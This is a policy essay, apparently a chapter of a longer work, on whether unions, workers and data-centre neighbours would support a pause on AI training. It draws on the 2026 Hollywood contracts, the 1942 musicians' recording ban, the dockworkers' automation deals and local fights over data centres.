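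A strike can cost the studios far more than it costs the union to organise. Famous members help too, because film stars can go without work for months and bring reporters to the picket line. They also give the unions some of the legitimacy that Trumbull thought mattered more than organisation. Most people can see why actors should control copies of their own faces.

### The AI clauses

In 2023 the writers struck for 148 days and the actors for 118. AI was one of several issues, but The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* calls it perhaps the biggest obstacle to ending the actors' strike. The writers won rules that companies must disclose any AI-generated material they give a writer and can't force writers to use AI tools. The actors won a requirement that companies get their consent and pay them for digital replicas, which are computer copies of a performer's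 voice or likeness.

About 78 per cent of the actors who voted approved that deal. CBS News reported that Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, thought 99 per cent probably would have approved it "if we set aside the AI issue". Many of those who voted no presumably wanted stronger limits on AI.

Video game performers went on strike next, from July 2024 to June 2025, mainly over AI. They won consent and disclosure rules for replicas, and the right to suspend their consent to new material during a strike. The union's 2025 contract for commercials also covers synthetic performers, which are AI-generated characters that don't copy any identifiable person. An advertiser who uses one alongside a human actor must pay one and a half session fees, plus pension and health contributions, according to DLA Piper (2025).

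The film and television studios refused to pay anything similar in 2026. Under the proposal, called the "Tilly Tax" after an AI-generated actress named Tilly Norwood, a studio using a synthetic performer would have paid into a fund whatever a human would have earned. Studio sources told TheWrap (*SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*) that the proposal was a non-starter because the studios' use of such performers was still hypothetical. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out what the actors got instead.

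| | Under the 2023 contract | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Replica a studio makes for a production | Needs consent and payment | Same rules if the studio builds it from existing footage without a scan |
| Replica from elsewhere, such as the performer's own | Needs consent, but the fee is negotiable | At least the day rate, plus residuals where a human would earn them |
| Replica that dubs a performance into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that start filming from July 2027 |
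| Replica during a strike | No explicit ban | Banned where the use needs consent and the performer could refuse to work |
| Synthetic performer | Studio must notify the union and bargain | Must also bring "significant additional value" |
| Selling performances as AI training data | No duty to tell the union | Studio must notify the union and discuss the licence if asked |

The contract does not define "significant additional value". A producer has to show that the synthetic performer offers something that neither a human nor a human's digital replica could. If the union disagrees, it can go to arbitration and ask for more than the wages a human would have earned. Crabtree-Ireland expects the process to take about a month and thinks the delay and uncertainty will deter producers. That may well work for minor roles, where hiring a human costs little. A studio that had planned a film around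 a synthetic star could probably accept the delay and the risk of damages.

The training clause is weaker. It gives the union the right to a meeting, but not to refuse the licence or be paid. It also applies only when a studio sells performances to an outside company for a commercial AI system that the public can use, so a studio could train its own private model without telling anyone.

The writers got much the same clause for scripts. Payment for training had been one of their key demands, according to Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026), but the studios refused. The writers did much better on health insurance, whose costs had been rising by 13 per cent a year. The deal should bring their health fund at least $321 million in extra contributions, $280 million of it new money from the companies. A union can press only so many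 demands at once, and in 2026 the writers needed a solvent health plan more urgently than royalties from AI.

WGA members approved their contract on 24 April by 4,282 votes to 456. SAG-AFTRA members approved theirs on 4 June, with 91.42 per cent of returned ballots in favour (SAG-AFTRA, *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension*, 2026). Only about 19 per cent of eligible SAG-AFTRA members voted, down from about 27 per cent in 2023 (Dalton, *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, 2026). Unlike a petition, the contract binds every major studio until 2030 regardless of how few members voted. The low turnout may matter more if the union ever has to threaten another strike.

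### Control over AI at work

These contracts don't stop anyone from training a model. They let studios use AI if the studios get consent, pay for it or justify it to the union. Some actors will see anything short of an outright ban as a failure, according to Feedbagel's *SAG-AFTRA's AI Deal Closes Key Loopholes in Hollywood Actor Protections*. But even these actors mean a ban on AI in Hollywood, which would not restrict frontier training.

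An actors' strike could keep an AI model out of a film, but it couldn't keep the model from being built. The unions can bargain with studios because studios employ their members, but OpenAI does not need actors to train its next model. American law also mostly forbids a union from striking to make its employer stop doing business with another company.

A training-only pause would give these unions fairly little. Studios could keep using existing models to make replicas, and new video generators might fall below the capability limit, as song generators probably would. A pause that also limited use could help much more if the limits covered entertainment. The unions might prefer to seek those limits in a separate bill, which would be easier to pass.

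The unions do have one strong reason to care how good AI models get. A strike works only because studios can't finish a film without the strikers. The 2026 contract restricts the use of members' replicas during a strike, but the restriction doesn't cover synthetic performers. If these become good enough to replace a striking cast, the unions will lose the bargaining power that won them their other gains. A union that planned ten years ahead might support a halt to training for this reason alone.

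### SAG-AFTRA and SB 1047

SAG-AFTRA has supported AI safety legislation before. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against disasters, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and to be able to shut their models down. SAG-AFTRA wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, calling the bill "a measured first step", according to The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024). More than 125 Hollywood figures then signed an open letter of support. Crabtree-Ireland and the union's president at the time both signed, as did 12 members of its national board, including Sean Astin, who is now president.

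The union was also tracking 18 other AI bills that year, mostly about replicas, deepfakes and copyright. Crabtree-Ireland told the Los Angeles Times that one of them, on contracts for digital replicas, was among the union's "top legislative priorities" (*SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas*, 2024). The Verge found that SB 1047 was the first AI bill the union had backed that did not directly concern its own industry.

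Newsom signed that bill and another on replicas at the union's Los Angeles headquarters. Less than two weeks later he vetoed SB 1047. Before the veto, someone in touch with the celebrities told The Verge that some of them felt Newsom had "played them" by signing the replica bills with great fanfare so that the public would think he had dealt with AI. Leicht sees this danger in broad coalitions. The veto doesn't seem to have damaged Newsom's relations with the union for long. In October 2025 its leaders thanked him for signing another law on performers' likenesses, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action ‘Against AI Abuse’*.

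SAG-AFTRA's support for SB 1047 seems to have been sincere, since the bill offered its members no special benefit. But that support consisted of letters, videos and social media posts, while members had given up 118 days of work for a contract that protected their own likenesses. SB 1047 would also have let companies keep training larger models. The union and its stars might well endorse a campaign for a pause, but there is little sign that members would give up pay or health insurance for one.

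### Four years between negotiations

Hollywood contracts usually last three years, but both 2026 agreements last four. The studios asked for the extra year because they wanted stability, and SAG-AFTRA agreed once the studios had made it worthwhile. Some members thought AI was moving too fast for such a long deal, according to Media City Groove.

The contracts expire in May and June 2030. If a pause began in 2027, the unions would be bargaining over AI again in about its third year, even if newspapers had lost interest. These fixed dates, which activist networks lack, should keep the unions from forgetting about AI entirely.

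Until then the unions have less power, because their contracts rule out strikes while in force. Their staff can still take studios to arbitration, ask about training licences and lobby for laws like the one SAG-AFTRA won in New York, which makes advertisers disclose synthetic performers. But all this work concerns AI in entertainment, so staff who spend the week on a dispute over a dubbed voice are unlikely to notice that a regulator has granted an AI company a waiver for a training run.

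A successful pause would also make AI less urgent for the unions in 2030. If synthetic performers had hardly improved since the last contract, members might reasonably decide to use their bargaining power on pensions instead.

### The musicians' recording ban

On 1 August 1942 the American Federation of Musicians stopped its members from making records, and some companies could not hire them again for more than two years.

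The union had already learned not to rely on the public. When sound films arrived in the late 1920s, about 18,000 theatre musicians lost their jobs. The union spent more than $1 million on newspaper advertisements that begged people to choose theatres with live orchestras, but not one theatre rehired its players. The union's president, James Petrillo, called the campaign "a colossal flop" in an article for members (Petrillo (1948)).

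By 1942 jukeboxes and radio stations were also replacing musicians. They played records for profit, and the performers received none of it. A court had ruled in 1940 that musicians could not stop a station from broadcasting a record it had bought. *The Silence Was Deafening* (Mars, 2016) quotes Petrillo's complaint that only in music does "the workman create the machine which destroys him". An actor whose performances train a video generator could make much the same complaint.

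Petrillo offered to allow records if the companies could guarantee that people would play them only at home. His real quarrel was with the radio stations, but the union had far more control over who made records than over who played them.

*The Musicians and Petrillo* (Leiter, 1953) explains how the union enforced the ban. Record companies needed a licence from the union to hire its musicians. Musicians who broke the ban faced expulsion, which would have kept them from working in the unionised theatres, clubs and studios where most professionals earned their living. Petrillo had prepared by bringing solo players into the union and cutting off the Boston Symphony, the last important non-union orchestra, from radio and recording. The British musicians' union helped by blocking exports of records to America. Members obeyed almost completely, and even the stars who lost recording income complained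 very little.

In a 1942 Gallup poll, 73 per cent of Americans wanted the government to take legal action against Petrillo, and 12 per cent were opposed. The Justice Department sued and lost. In June 1944 the National War Labor Board ordered the musicians back to work, and in October President Roosevelt personally asked Petrillo to comply, but he refused. An organised group can evidently hold out for years against a large majority whose members each care only a little.

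But the ban didn't completely cut off the supply of records. The union had given about five weeks' notice, which the companies used to stockpile recordings. They also reissued old ones. A Frank Sinatra record that had sold fewer than 8,000 copies in 1939 sold a million in 1943, according to DownBeat magazine. Singers were outside the union, so Bing Crosby and others recorded with choirs instead of bands until Petrillo threatened to retaliate. Some musicians recorded under false names, and other records came in from Mexico and Cuba. Petrillo exempted recordings for the armed forces. The companies were also short of shellac, which records were made from, so they couldn't have pressed as many as usual even without the ban.

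The record companies' stockpile lost its value within months, because nobody in July 1942 could have recorded the hit songs of 1943. AI companies would have an even better stockpile under a training-only pause, because they could sell their existing models throughout the pause.

In February 1943 the union demanded a fee on every record, to be paid into a fund that would create work for unemployed musicians. Decca, whose only business was records, agreed that September. RCA Victor and Columbia had links to radio networks, so they had enough money to wait and feared that the networks would have to pay next. But Decca was recording almost all the new songs, and artists at RCA Victor and Columbia were threatening to leave. The two companies gave in on 11 November 1944, more than 27 months after the ban began.

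The fee ranged from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record to five cents on a two-dollar one. It brought in about $4.5 million by the end of 1947, according to the Music Performance Trust Fund (2022). That was roughly $35 for each of the union's about 130,000 members, and the union spent the money on hiring musicians for free public concerts. In exchange for the fee, Leiter points out, the union abandoned one of its main aims. Radio stations could still play as many records as they liked, and the settlement cost them nothing because record prices did not rise. In 1949 fewer than one in four AM stations employed musicians all year.

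Congress then acted against the union, partly because Petrillo had kept school orchestras off the radio. A 1946 law limited the pressure the union could put on broadcasters. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 outlawed the fund in its existing form, because the union alone controlled the money. Petrillo announced that his members would never again work for a recording company, and they stopped recording on 1 January 1948.

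Few people believed him. The largest companies had stockpiled enough music for several years, and imports and bootleg records soon weakened the ban further. In December the two sides agreed on a new fund with an independent trustee, and recording resumed at once. The union had begun the first ban to protect live music from records, but it fought the second in large part to keep its royalties. Those royalties had grown every year as the companies made more new records, so a permanent ban would have destroyed the union's income.

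The money also divided the members. Royalties on each record went into the fund, and the players who had made the record saw little benefit. In 1958 a group of recording musicians in Los Angeles broke away and formed a rival union, according to the American Federation of Musicians.

Petrillo could trade away his ban because he had imposed it himself. A union couldn't trade away a pause that Congress had passed, but it could stop defending the pause. AI companies already know what they might offer the writers in return, because in 2026 the writers asked the studios for payment when their scripts are used to train a model.

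## Workers who fear losing their jobs

Screenwriters and actors could bargain over AI because most of them already belonged to a union, but most of the office workers whose jobs AI threatens don't belong to one. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026), only 5.9 per cent of American private-sector workers are union members.

| Occupation | Workers in 2025 | Share in a union |
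|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 6.5 million | 3.7% |
| Business and financial | 9.1 million | 4.7% |
| Office and administrative support | 15.8 million | 8.7% |
| Construction and extraction | 6.9 million | 16.4% |
| Education, training and library | 9.4 million | 32.5% |

These rates include government workers, who are more than five times as likely as private-sector workers to belong to a union, so the rates in private offices are probably lower. In private finance companies, the rate is 0.8 per cent. Computer, business and office support occupations employ about 31 million people but have only about 2 million union members. Construction has less than a quarter as many workers but more than half as many union members.

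### Jobs that nobody gets

So far AI seems to have kept more people from being hired than it has put out of work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, studied payroll records from ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the others. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations therefore fell by about 19 per cent relative to the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81), mostly because employers hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more. The researchers found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no widespread displacement across the economy.

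AI may not be the whole explanation. Fortune (2026) reports that critics blame high interest rates and earlier overhiring by technology companies. The gap remained when the researchers left out technology companies and controlled for interest rates. But it shrank when they accounted for education, and some of it opened before many people were using AI.

A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found a similar pattern for workers of all ages. The United States has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, and the shortfall comes from slower hiring (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

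Other researchers have found little damage. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined the summer of 2026, because unemployment among new graduates peaks every summer. They found that unemployment was not significantly higher than in earlier summers, even when they included graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one. This is compatible with the payroll findings, because a graduate who fails to become an analyst and works in a shop instead is worse off but not unemployed.

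AI may also be holding down pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, found no detectable effect on employment but slower real wage growth in the jobs where people use AI most. It puts the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in summer 2026. About 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9 per cent said AI had helped them get a promotion or other advancement. Three per cent of American employees would still be more than 4 million people, although workers do not always know why they lost a job.

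People who were never hired know even less than dismissed workers about whether AI was the reason. A graduate whose applications go unanswered cannot tell which employers used AI instead, and has no colleagues to organise with, whereas 200 clerks dismissed from the same office share a grievance and can contact one another. Unions mostly represent people who already have jobs, and only 4.7 per cent of employees under 25 belong to one.

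Mass layoffs could still come. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that roughly 11 million Americans in declining occupations may need to change jobs over the next decade, most of them in office, shop and transport jobs with below-average pay. Workers would be easier to organise after sudden dismissals on that scale than they have been during slow hiring.

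### A large stake in small pieces

In "Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss" (2011), the economists Steven Davis and Till von Wachter found that even when national unemployment was below 6 per cent, men who lost steady jobs in mass layoffs went on to lose an average of 1.4 years' earnings over the rest of their careers. For the median full-time office support worker, who earns $981 a week, or about $51,000 a year, a similar loss would come to about $71,000.

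Suppose a pause made each of these workers ten percentage points less likely to lose their job. The pause would be worth about $7,100 to each worker, 71 times as much as to the ordinary adult in the worked example of Olson's condition. It would be worth about $112 billion to all 15.8 million office support workers together, more than the $100 billion that the ten companies in that example stood to gain by defeating it. But a worker who paid for the $100 million campaign alone would get back only 1/14,000 of the cost.

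Workers who fear losing their jobs are the most diffuse group with a financial stake in restricting AI. An author with one book in the Anthropic settlement had less money at stake than these workers but could rely on a class action, whereas workers cannot win damages for jobs that companies never advertised.

### Fear and votes

Workers could still vote for restrictions, since voting takes so little effort. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71 per cent of Americans said they were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently.

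People worry more about jobs in the country as a whole than about their own. Two Pew Research Center surveys published in early 2025 found that 64 per cent of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, while only 32 per cent of workers expected it to leave fewer opportunities for them personally. When Gallup asked Americans that year to name the country's most important problem, very few mentioned technology of any kind. AI became a much bigger political issue in 2026, but Mills Rodrigo (2026) points out in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that the most visible opposition was to data centres.

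Workers who learn more about the threat from automation may not change what they want from government. "No Rage Against the Machines" (2019), by the political scientist Baobao Zhang, describes three survey experiments in which American workers were told what automation was doing to jobs. The workers became more convinced that automation was a threat, but their views on welfare, immigration and trade stayed the same. Zhang did not ask about banning the technology, and in 2019 the threat to office work was mostly hypothetical.

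People who lose out to machines seem to vote differently. In "Political Machinery" (2018), Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found that Donald Trump did better in 2016 in areas where industry had adopted more robots. They estimated that he would have lost Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the election, if robots had not spread in the preceding years. But even if displaced workers decided the election, they did not get a law about the machines that replaced them. Neither candidate had campaigned to restrict robots, and robots kept spreading afterwards.

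### A divided labour movement

Unionised workers disagree about AI. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) quotes Arthur Wheaton, director of labour studies at a Cornell University centre in Buffalo, as saying, "One loses, the other might gain."

The Teamsters, who represent many truck and delivery drivers, want a human "safety operator" in every robotaxi and self-driving truck. In 2023 and 2024, California's legislature passed bills requiring one in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Newsom vetoed both. A driver in the cab would satisfy this demand no matter how powerful general-purpose models became. A pause on frontier AI might not apply to the systems that drive trucks, since most are built for that one task.

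The AFL-CIO, the federation of most American unions, is asking state legislatures to stop employers from using AI to spy on workers and AI from making health care decisions without human oversight. Both demands concern how companies use AI, not which models they train.

The American Federation of Teachers comes closer to the AI safety movement's concerns. Its president, Randi Weingarten, said in September 2026 that warnings of rogue AI extinguishing humanity "are no longer the stuff of science fiction", according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*. But her union runs a $23 million academy with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI. She appeared with Bernie Sanders when he presented his bill to halt data centre construction, but her union does not support a national moratorium.

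The companies' money comes to about $13 for each of the union's roughly 1.8 million members, which seems too little to have bought the union's position. But it does make the companies patrons of one of the union's programmes. Walker found that patrons quietly influence what a group asks for, which is a reason to watch whether the union's safety demands weaken.

The building trades have sided with the AI industry. Excluding data centres, private non-residential construction in America fell by almost 8 per cent in the year to June 2026. Spending on data centres reached a record $6.5 billion in July, and one Washington-area branch of the electricians' union has taken on hundreds of new apprentices because of data centre work. North America's Building Trades Unions, an alliance of 14 construction unions, announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March and a labour agreement for an OpenAI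 data centre campus in Michigan in April.

In September, five unions went further and helped found the American Infrastructure Alliance with OpenAI, the investment firm Blackstone, Blackstone's data centre company QTS and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The unions represent electricians, plumbers, ironworkers, sheet metal workers and insulation workers. Nichols (2026) reports in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* that the alliance wants to prevent moratoriums by agreeing standards for data centres with state and local officials. It plans to start in seven states, including Texas, Ohio and Pennsylvania, and wants union members to help persuade officials there.

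The alliance gives the AI companies the support of union voters, which they could not easily buy. An electrician who tells a state senator that a moratorium would put local people out of work is also a more sympathetic witness than an executive, which matters if Trumbull is right about legitimacy.

Some unions do want to slow data centre construction. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) reports that unions representing nurses, university professors and flight attendants are among those backing the moratorium bill. In September Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, argued that unions should jointly oppose data centres because of the technology the centres make possible. Turner's members do the kind of work AI might replace, but few office workers belong to any union.

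### Who inside labour would lose from a pause

A pause would not necessarily stop construction, because data centres also run existing models. But training and research use a lot of computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, only about $2 billion of it on running models for users. That split has probably changed since, but a company that could not train larger models would presumably cancel some of its planned data centres.

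Full-time construction workers who belong to a union earn a median of $1,561 a week, so losing six months' work would cost one of them about $41,000. That is almost six times what the pause is worth to the office worker. The construction worker would also know which cancelled project was responsible. Unions would lose too, because employers in the building trades typically pay into a union's health, pension and apprenticeship funds for each hour members work. These workers therefore have a concentrated interest in avoiding a pause and an existing organisation to represent them.

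Construction unions may want something in return for their alliance with the industry, though. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) argues that public opposition to AI puts them in a strong position to demand job protection and a share of the profits from AI companies. A government that wanted their support for a pause could offer them other work, such as building power lines or housing, but it would have to arrange this before the data centre jobs disappeared.

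Retirement savings give other workers a reason to hesitate. Mills Rodrigo argues that much of their financial future depends on AI's success, because AI companies are holding up the stock market. Suppose a worker has $100,000 in a retirement account, half of it in shares and a third of those in companies whose value depends heavily on AI. If a pause cut the price of those shares by 30 per cent, the account would lose

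$100,000 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 30% = $5,000.

That would cancel most of the $7,100 the pause was worth to the office worker. A worker with little saved would lose almost nothing, and younger workers, who face the worst of the hiring slowdown, tend to have the smallest accounts.

Traditional pensions, by contrast, promise a fixed income, so a fall in share prices would hit the employer or taxpayers first, although the employer might then offer smaller pay rises. The trustees of a private-sector pension fund must put members' financial interests as pensioners first, so they can't sell AI shares just because AI threatens members' jobs.

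Owning shares gives unions some influence. In 2024, AFL-CIO funds proposed that Apple and Netflix disclose more about their use of AI, and the proposals received more than a third of the votes at each company. But disclosure costs shareholders very little, and the funds had no reason to ask for a halt that would have reduced the value of their own investment.

### What unions ask for

A federation has a reason to avoid the subject of data centres when its building trades unions want more of them and its office workers' union wants fewer. Mills Rodrigo says this disunity makes labour's national leaders reluctant to join the opposition to data centres. They tend to ask instead for measures that benefit every union.

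The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, produced with the AFL-CIO's technology institute, recommends the PRO Act, which would make it easier to form unions and punish employers who obstruct them. A companion paper covers unemployment insurance. Advance notice of layoffs is another common demand. Federal law already requires most employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' warning of a mass layoff. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would make large companies report layoffs caused by AI.

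These measures would help people who have jobs, but they would do little for a graduate who can't get one. Layoff notices go to employees, unemployment insurance usually depends on past earnings, and a union contract covers people an employer has already hired. A pause might do more for that graduate by preventing future models from closing off more occupations.

Unions still have good reason to put the PRO Act first. It would help their members in disputes that have nothing to do with AI, and bring in new members and dues. The House of Representatives passed it in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate never did. A labour movement that can't get its own top priority through Congress has little influence left to push for an AI pause. AI companies would lose little by offering to support better unemployment insurance, but supporting the PRO Act would put them at odds with most other employers.

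### Existing models and new ones

A training-only pause would not help someone who has already lost a job to AI. It might not save other workers' jobs either, because companies could keep introducing existing models into more offices for years. McKinsey estimates that 6 million to 16 million workers may need to move, depending partly on how fast employers adopt automation.

The five-year pause would most help workers whose jobs existing models can't do. It might give a 60-year-old bookkeeper enough time to retire, or a younger one enough time to retrain. But these workers would not yet have been harmed, and they might not realise that they still had jobs because of the pause. In its fourth year, the people angriest about AI would probably be those whom existing models had replaced.

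| Group | Main demand | Effect of a training-only pause |
|---|---|---|
| Teamsters | A human operator in self-driving vehicles | Little, if driving systems fall outside the pause |
| AFL-CIO | Limits on surveillance and automated decisions | Existing systems could continue |
| American Federation of Teachers | Safety rules | Would address its fears about more powerful models |
| Building trades | More data centres | Might cost members work |
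| Office and Professional Employees | Opposition to data centres | Might slow construction, but would not remove AI from offices |

A pause that also limited how companies use AI could give unions much more. It might require a human to approve dismissals, or it might prevent companies from replacing call centre staff with a model. Workers would then have a protection they could see, and a reason to complain if a regulator weakened it.

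Limits on the use of AI would also create many more opponents than a pause on training alone. A training-only pause would directly restrict a few AI developers, while limits on use would apply to every bank, hospital and retailer that had planned to save money with AI. Unions might do better to seek limits industry by industry, where they know the employers and have members who can strike. A campaign for a pause could end up with labour supporting its clauses on use but not defending its clause on training.

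### Two bargains on the docks

Dockworkers have fought over automation for longer than almost any other American workers, and their two main unions chose different strategies.

The West Coast dockworkers' union, now called the International Longshore and Warehouse Union, had work rules that slowed cargo handling. Some gangs had more men than they needed, and men sometimes unloaded a pallet on the dock and then loaded it again. By the late 1950s, the union's leader, Harry Bridges, had concluded that it could not keep machines out indefinitely and should sell the rules while they were still worth something.

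Under the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of 1960, employers could introduce machines and cut the size of work gangs. In exchange, they promised not to lay off fully registered men and paid about $5 million a year into a fund for five and a half years. The fund paid for earlier retirement and guaranteed registered men a minimum weekly income if machines reduced their work.

Trade grew so much that the income guarantee was never needed. But it had excluded casual dockworkers and a second tier of registered men, many of them younger. The union had protected its existing members and let employers reduce the number of future ones. Employers appear to be using AI in offices the same way, keeping current workers and hiring fewer new ones.

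The deal cost employers roughly $330 a year for each of about 15,000 registered men, or about $3,700 each in today's money. Paying the same amount to all 2 million union members in computer, business and office support work would cost about $7.4 billion a year. That is less than a quarter of Anthropic's annualized revenue for the first half of 2026. Employers who saved money by using AI would presumably pay most of it. The 29 million non-union workers in those occupations would get nothing.

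The conflict continued after the West Coast bargain. Shipping containers moved much of the packing from the docks to inland warehouses, where other workers did it for less. In 1971 the dockworkers began a strike that lasted 134 days in total. They won a stronger pay guarantee but could not stop the use of containers. In 2008 the union agreed to let employers automate whole terminals. When a Los Angeles terminal introduced driverless container vehicles in 2019, local union members protested for months, but the terminal went ahead.

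The International Longshoremen's Association, on the East and Gulf coasts, also accepted containers in return for money. Employers paid a royalty on containers from 1960, and the union later won a guaranteed annual income for dockworkers in New York. The number of dockworkers there still fell from more than 30,000 in the 1950s to a few thousand.

The union has been much stricter about automated terminals. Its 2018 contract banned fully automated terminals and equipment. In June 2024 it broke off talks on a new contract after finding that a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was using an automatic gate to process trucks without union labour. On 1 October, about 45,000 members closed ports from Maine to Texas in the union's first coastwide strike since 1977.

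Employers offered a pay rise of about 62 per cent over six years, and the strike ended after three days, but automation remained unresolved. In December Trump, then president-elect, said that the money automation saved was not worth the harm to workers. In February 2025 members voted by almost 99 per cent to approve a contract that kept the ban on full automation but let employers bring in partly automated cranes if they also added jobs. The contract runs until September 2030, when the ban will have lasted 12 years.

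So an organised group can defend a restriction on technology for much longer than a five-year pause, without most of the public paying attention. But the dockworkers had advantages that office workers lack. A few tens of thousands of people could stop half the country's container trade, and each had a well-paid job to protect. They also only had to keep automated cranes out of their own ports, not stop anyone from inventing or building them.

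The dispute in Mobile began because union members were at the terminal and could see the gate. Few union members work inside AI companies, so few would be able to notice an illegal training run. Workers who build and maintain the data centres might be more likely to notice one, but many belong to the unions that have joined OpenAI's alliance.

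## Neighbours of data centres

The building trades want more data centres, which house the computers that train AI models or run them for users. But many of the people who would live next to these buildings don't want them. People who dislike AI live all over the country, and few of them have more at stake than anyone else. A data centre's neighbours do have more at stake, because most of its noise, water use and construction traffic affects them.

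Suppose a developer plans a data centre near 400 houses worth $300,000 each, and each owner expects to lose a tenth of that value, or $30,000. If a lawyer, a noise expert and some yard signs cost $100,000, an owner who paid for the whole campaign would get back 30 per cent of the money, compared with a millionth for the ordinary adult in the worked example of Olson's condition. No owner would come out ahead by paying alone, but any four could by sharing the cost. The numbers are invented, but under them the neighbours are what Olson calls an intermediate group, whose members notice when one of them doesn't contribute.

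Higher power bills are a less concentrated cost, because a utility that builds new lines for a data centre may recover the money from all its customers, most of whom live too far away to be affected by the noise.

Neighbours also need to persuade very few people. Most data centre cancellations happen because a town, county or state refuses a permit, according to Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026). A county board may have only five members, who live nearby and need local votes. If the board approves the project anyway, opponents can sue. Arnold & Porter's *Fast Tracked but Not Frictionless* (2026) describes a threatened lawsuit over muddy water running off more than 350 acres of cleared land at a data centre campus in Georgia.

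Developers have often made neighbours angrier by keeping their plans secret. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, found non-disclosure agreements in 25 of the 31 Virginia localities that had or expected a data centre.

### Refusals in 2026

In March 2026 Gallup found that about seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area, including 48 per cent who were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Heatmap's polling put opposition at 71 per cent in the autumn, up from 42 per cent a year earlier. Most of these people were answering about a building that nobody had proposed. Their opposition is as diffuse as any other opinion, and they give up nothing by expressing it.

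People's responses to real proposals are better evidence. *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026) cites a monitoring group's count of at least 106 data centres, representing about $198 billion of planned investment, that developers had to delay or abandon amid local opposition in the first half of 2026. But developers have more than 2,800 others in development, and a developer who loses in one county can apply in another.

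Many places have passed a moratorium (a temporary halt on approvals), and some have banned data centres outright. On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres. They voted against the industry in 40 of them, according to Williams (2026), *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*. Liu and colleagues count slightly more successful restrictions and report that at least 17 were total bans.

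State governments have been more cautious. Legislators in more than 30 states filed over 300 bills on data centres in 2026, according to LexBlog, but many of these would only change who pays for electricity or make companies report their water use. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium, which the governor vetoed. States may become less cautious in 2027, because new Democratic governors in at least nine states campaigned on pausing or restricting construction.

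### The permitting law

A local board can refuse a data centre only as long as higher levels of government let it. In Britain, developers of eligible data centres can apply for a national status that lets them bypass the local council, as *UK gives data centers option to apply for national importance status* in Tom's Hardware reports. American opponents of data centres feared that Congress would do something similar through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state or local laws on the same subject.

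They had in mind the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced in September 2026. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November. The House passed it by 249 to 176 on 1 December (Groetzinger, 2026, *House passes BAAJA, locking in Trump's attacks on public lands*), and President Trump signed it two days later. The law is nearly 500 pages long and covers permits for projects ranging from pipelines to public transport. Heatmap identifies four parts that matter for data centres.

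| Part of the Act | What it changes | Likely effect on data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Power lines | Utilities and grid operators must plan and build a much larger grid | Faster connections |
| Electricity costs | Large data centres must pay upfront for the grid upgrades they need and report their energy use | Higher costs |
| Gas pipelines | States lose some of their power to block pipelines over water quality | Easier to run a private gas plant on site |
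| Environmental review | Reviews become narrower, and opponents have less time to sue | Faster approval where a project needs a federal permit |

Supporters presented the Act as a way to make data centres pay their share. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Senator Martin Heinrich, who helped write it, cited an estimate that data centres would contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under existing policy. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, calculated that the new rules could double a data centre's energy costs and raise a project's total cost by 10 per cent. Labour unions and the clean energy industry backed the Act, while environmental and tribal groups opposed it.

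Critics thought the industry was getting far more than it gave up. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) called the Act a "backdoor bailout" that preempts the few powers local, state and tribal authorities have over big technology companies. *From Data Centers to Silencing Community Voices* (Gumm, 2026) reports that more than 120 legal scholars also urged the House to amend the bill heavily or reject it.

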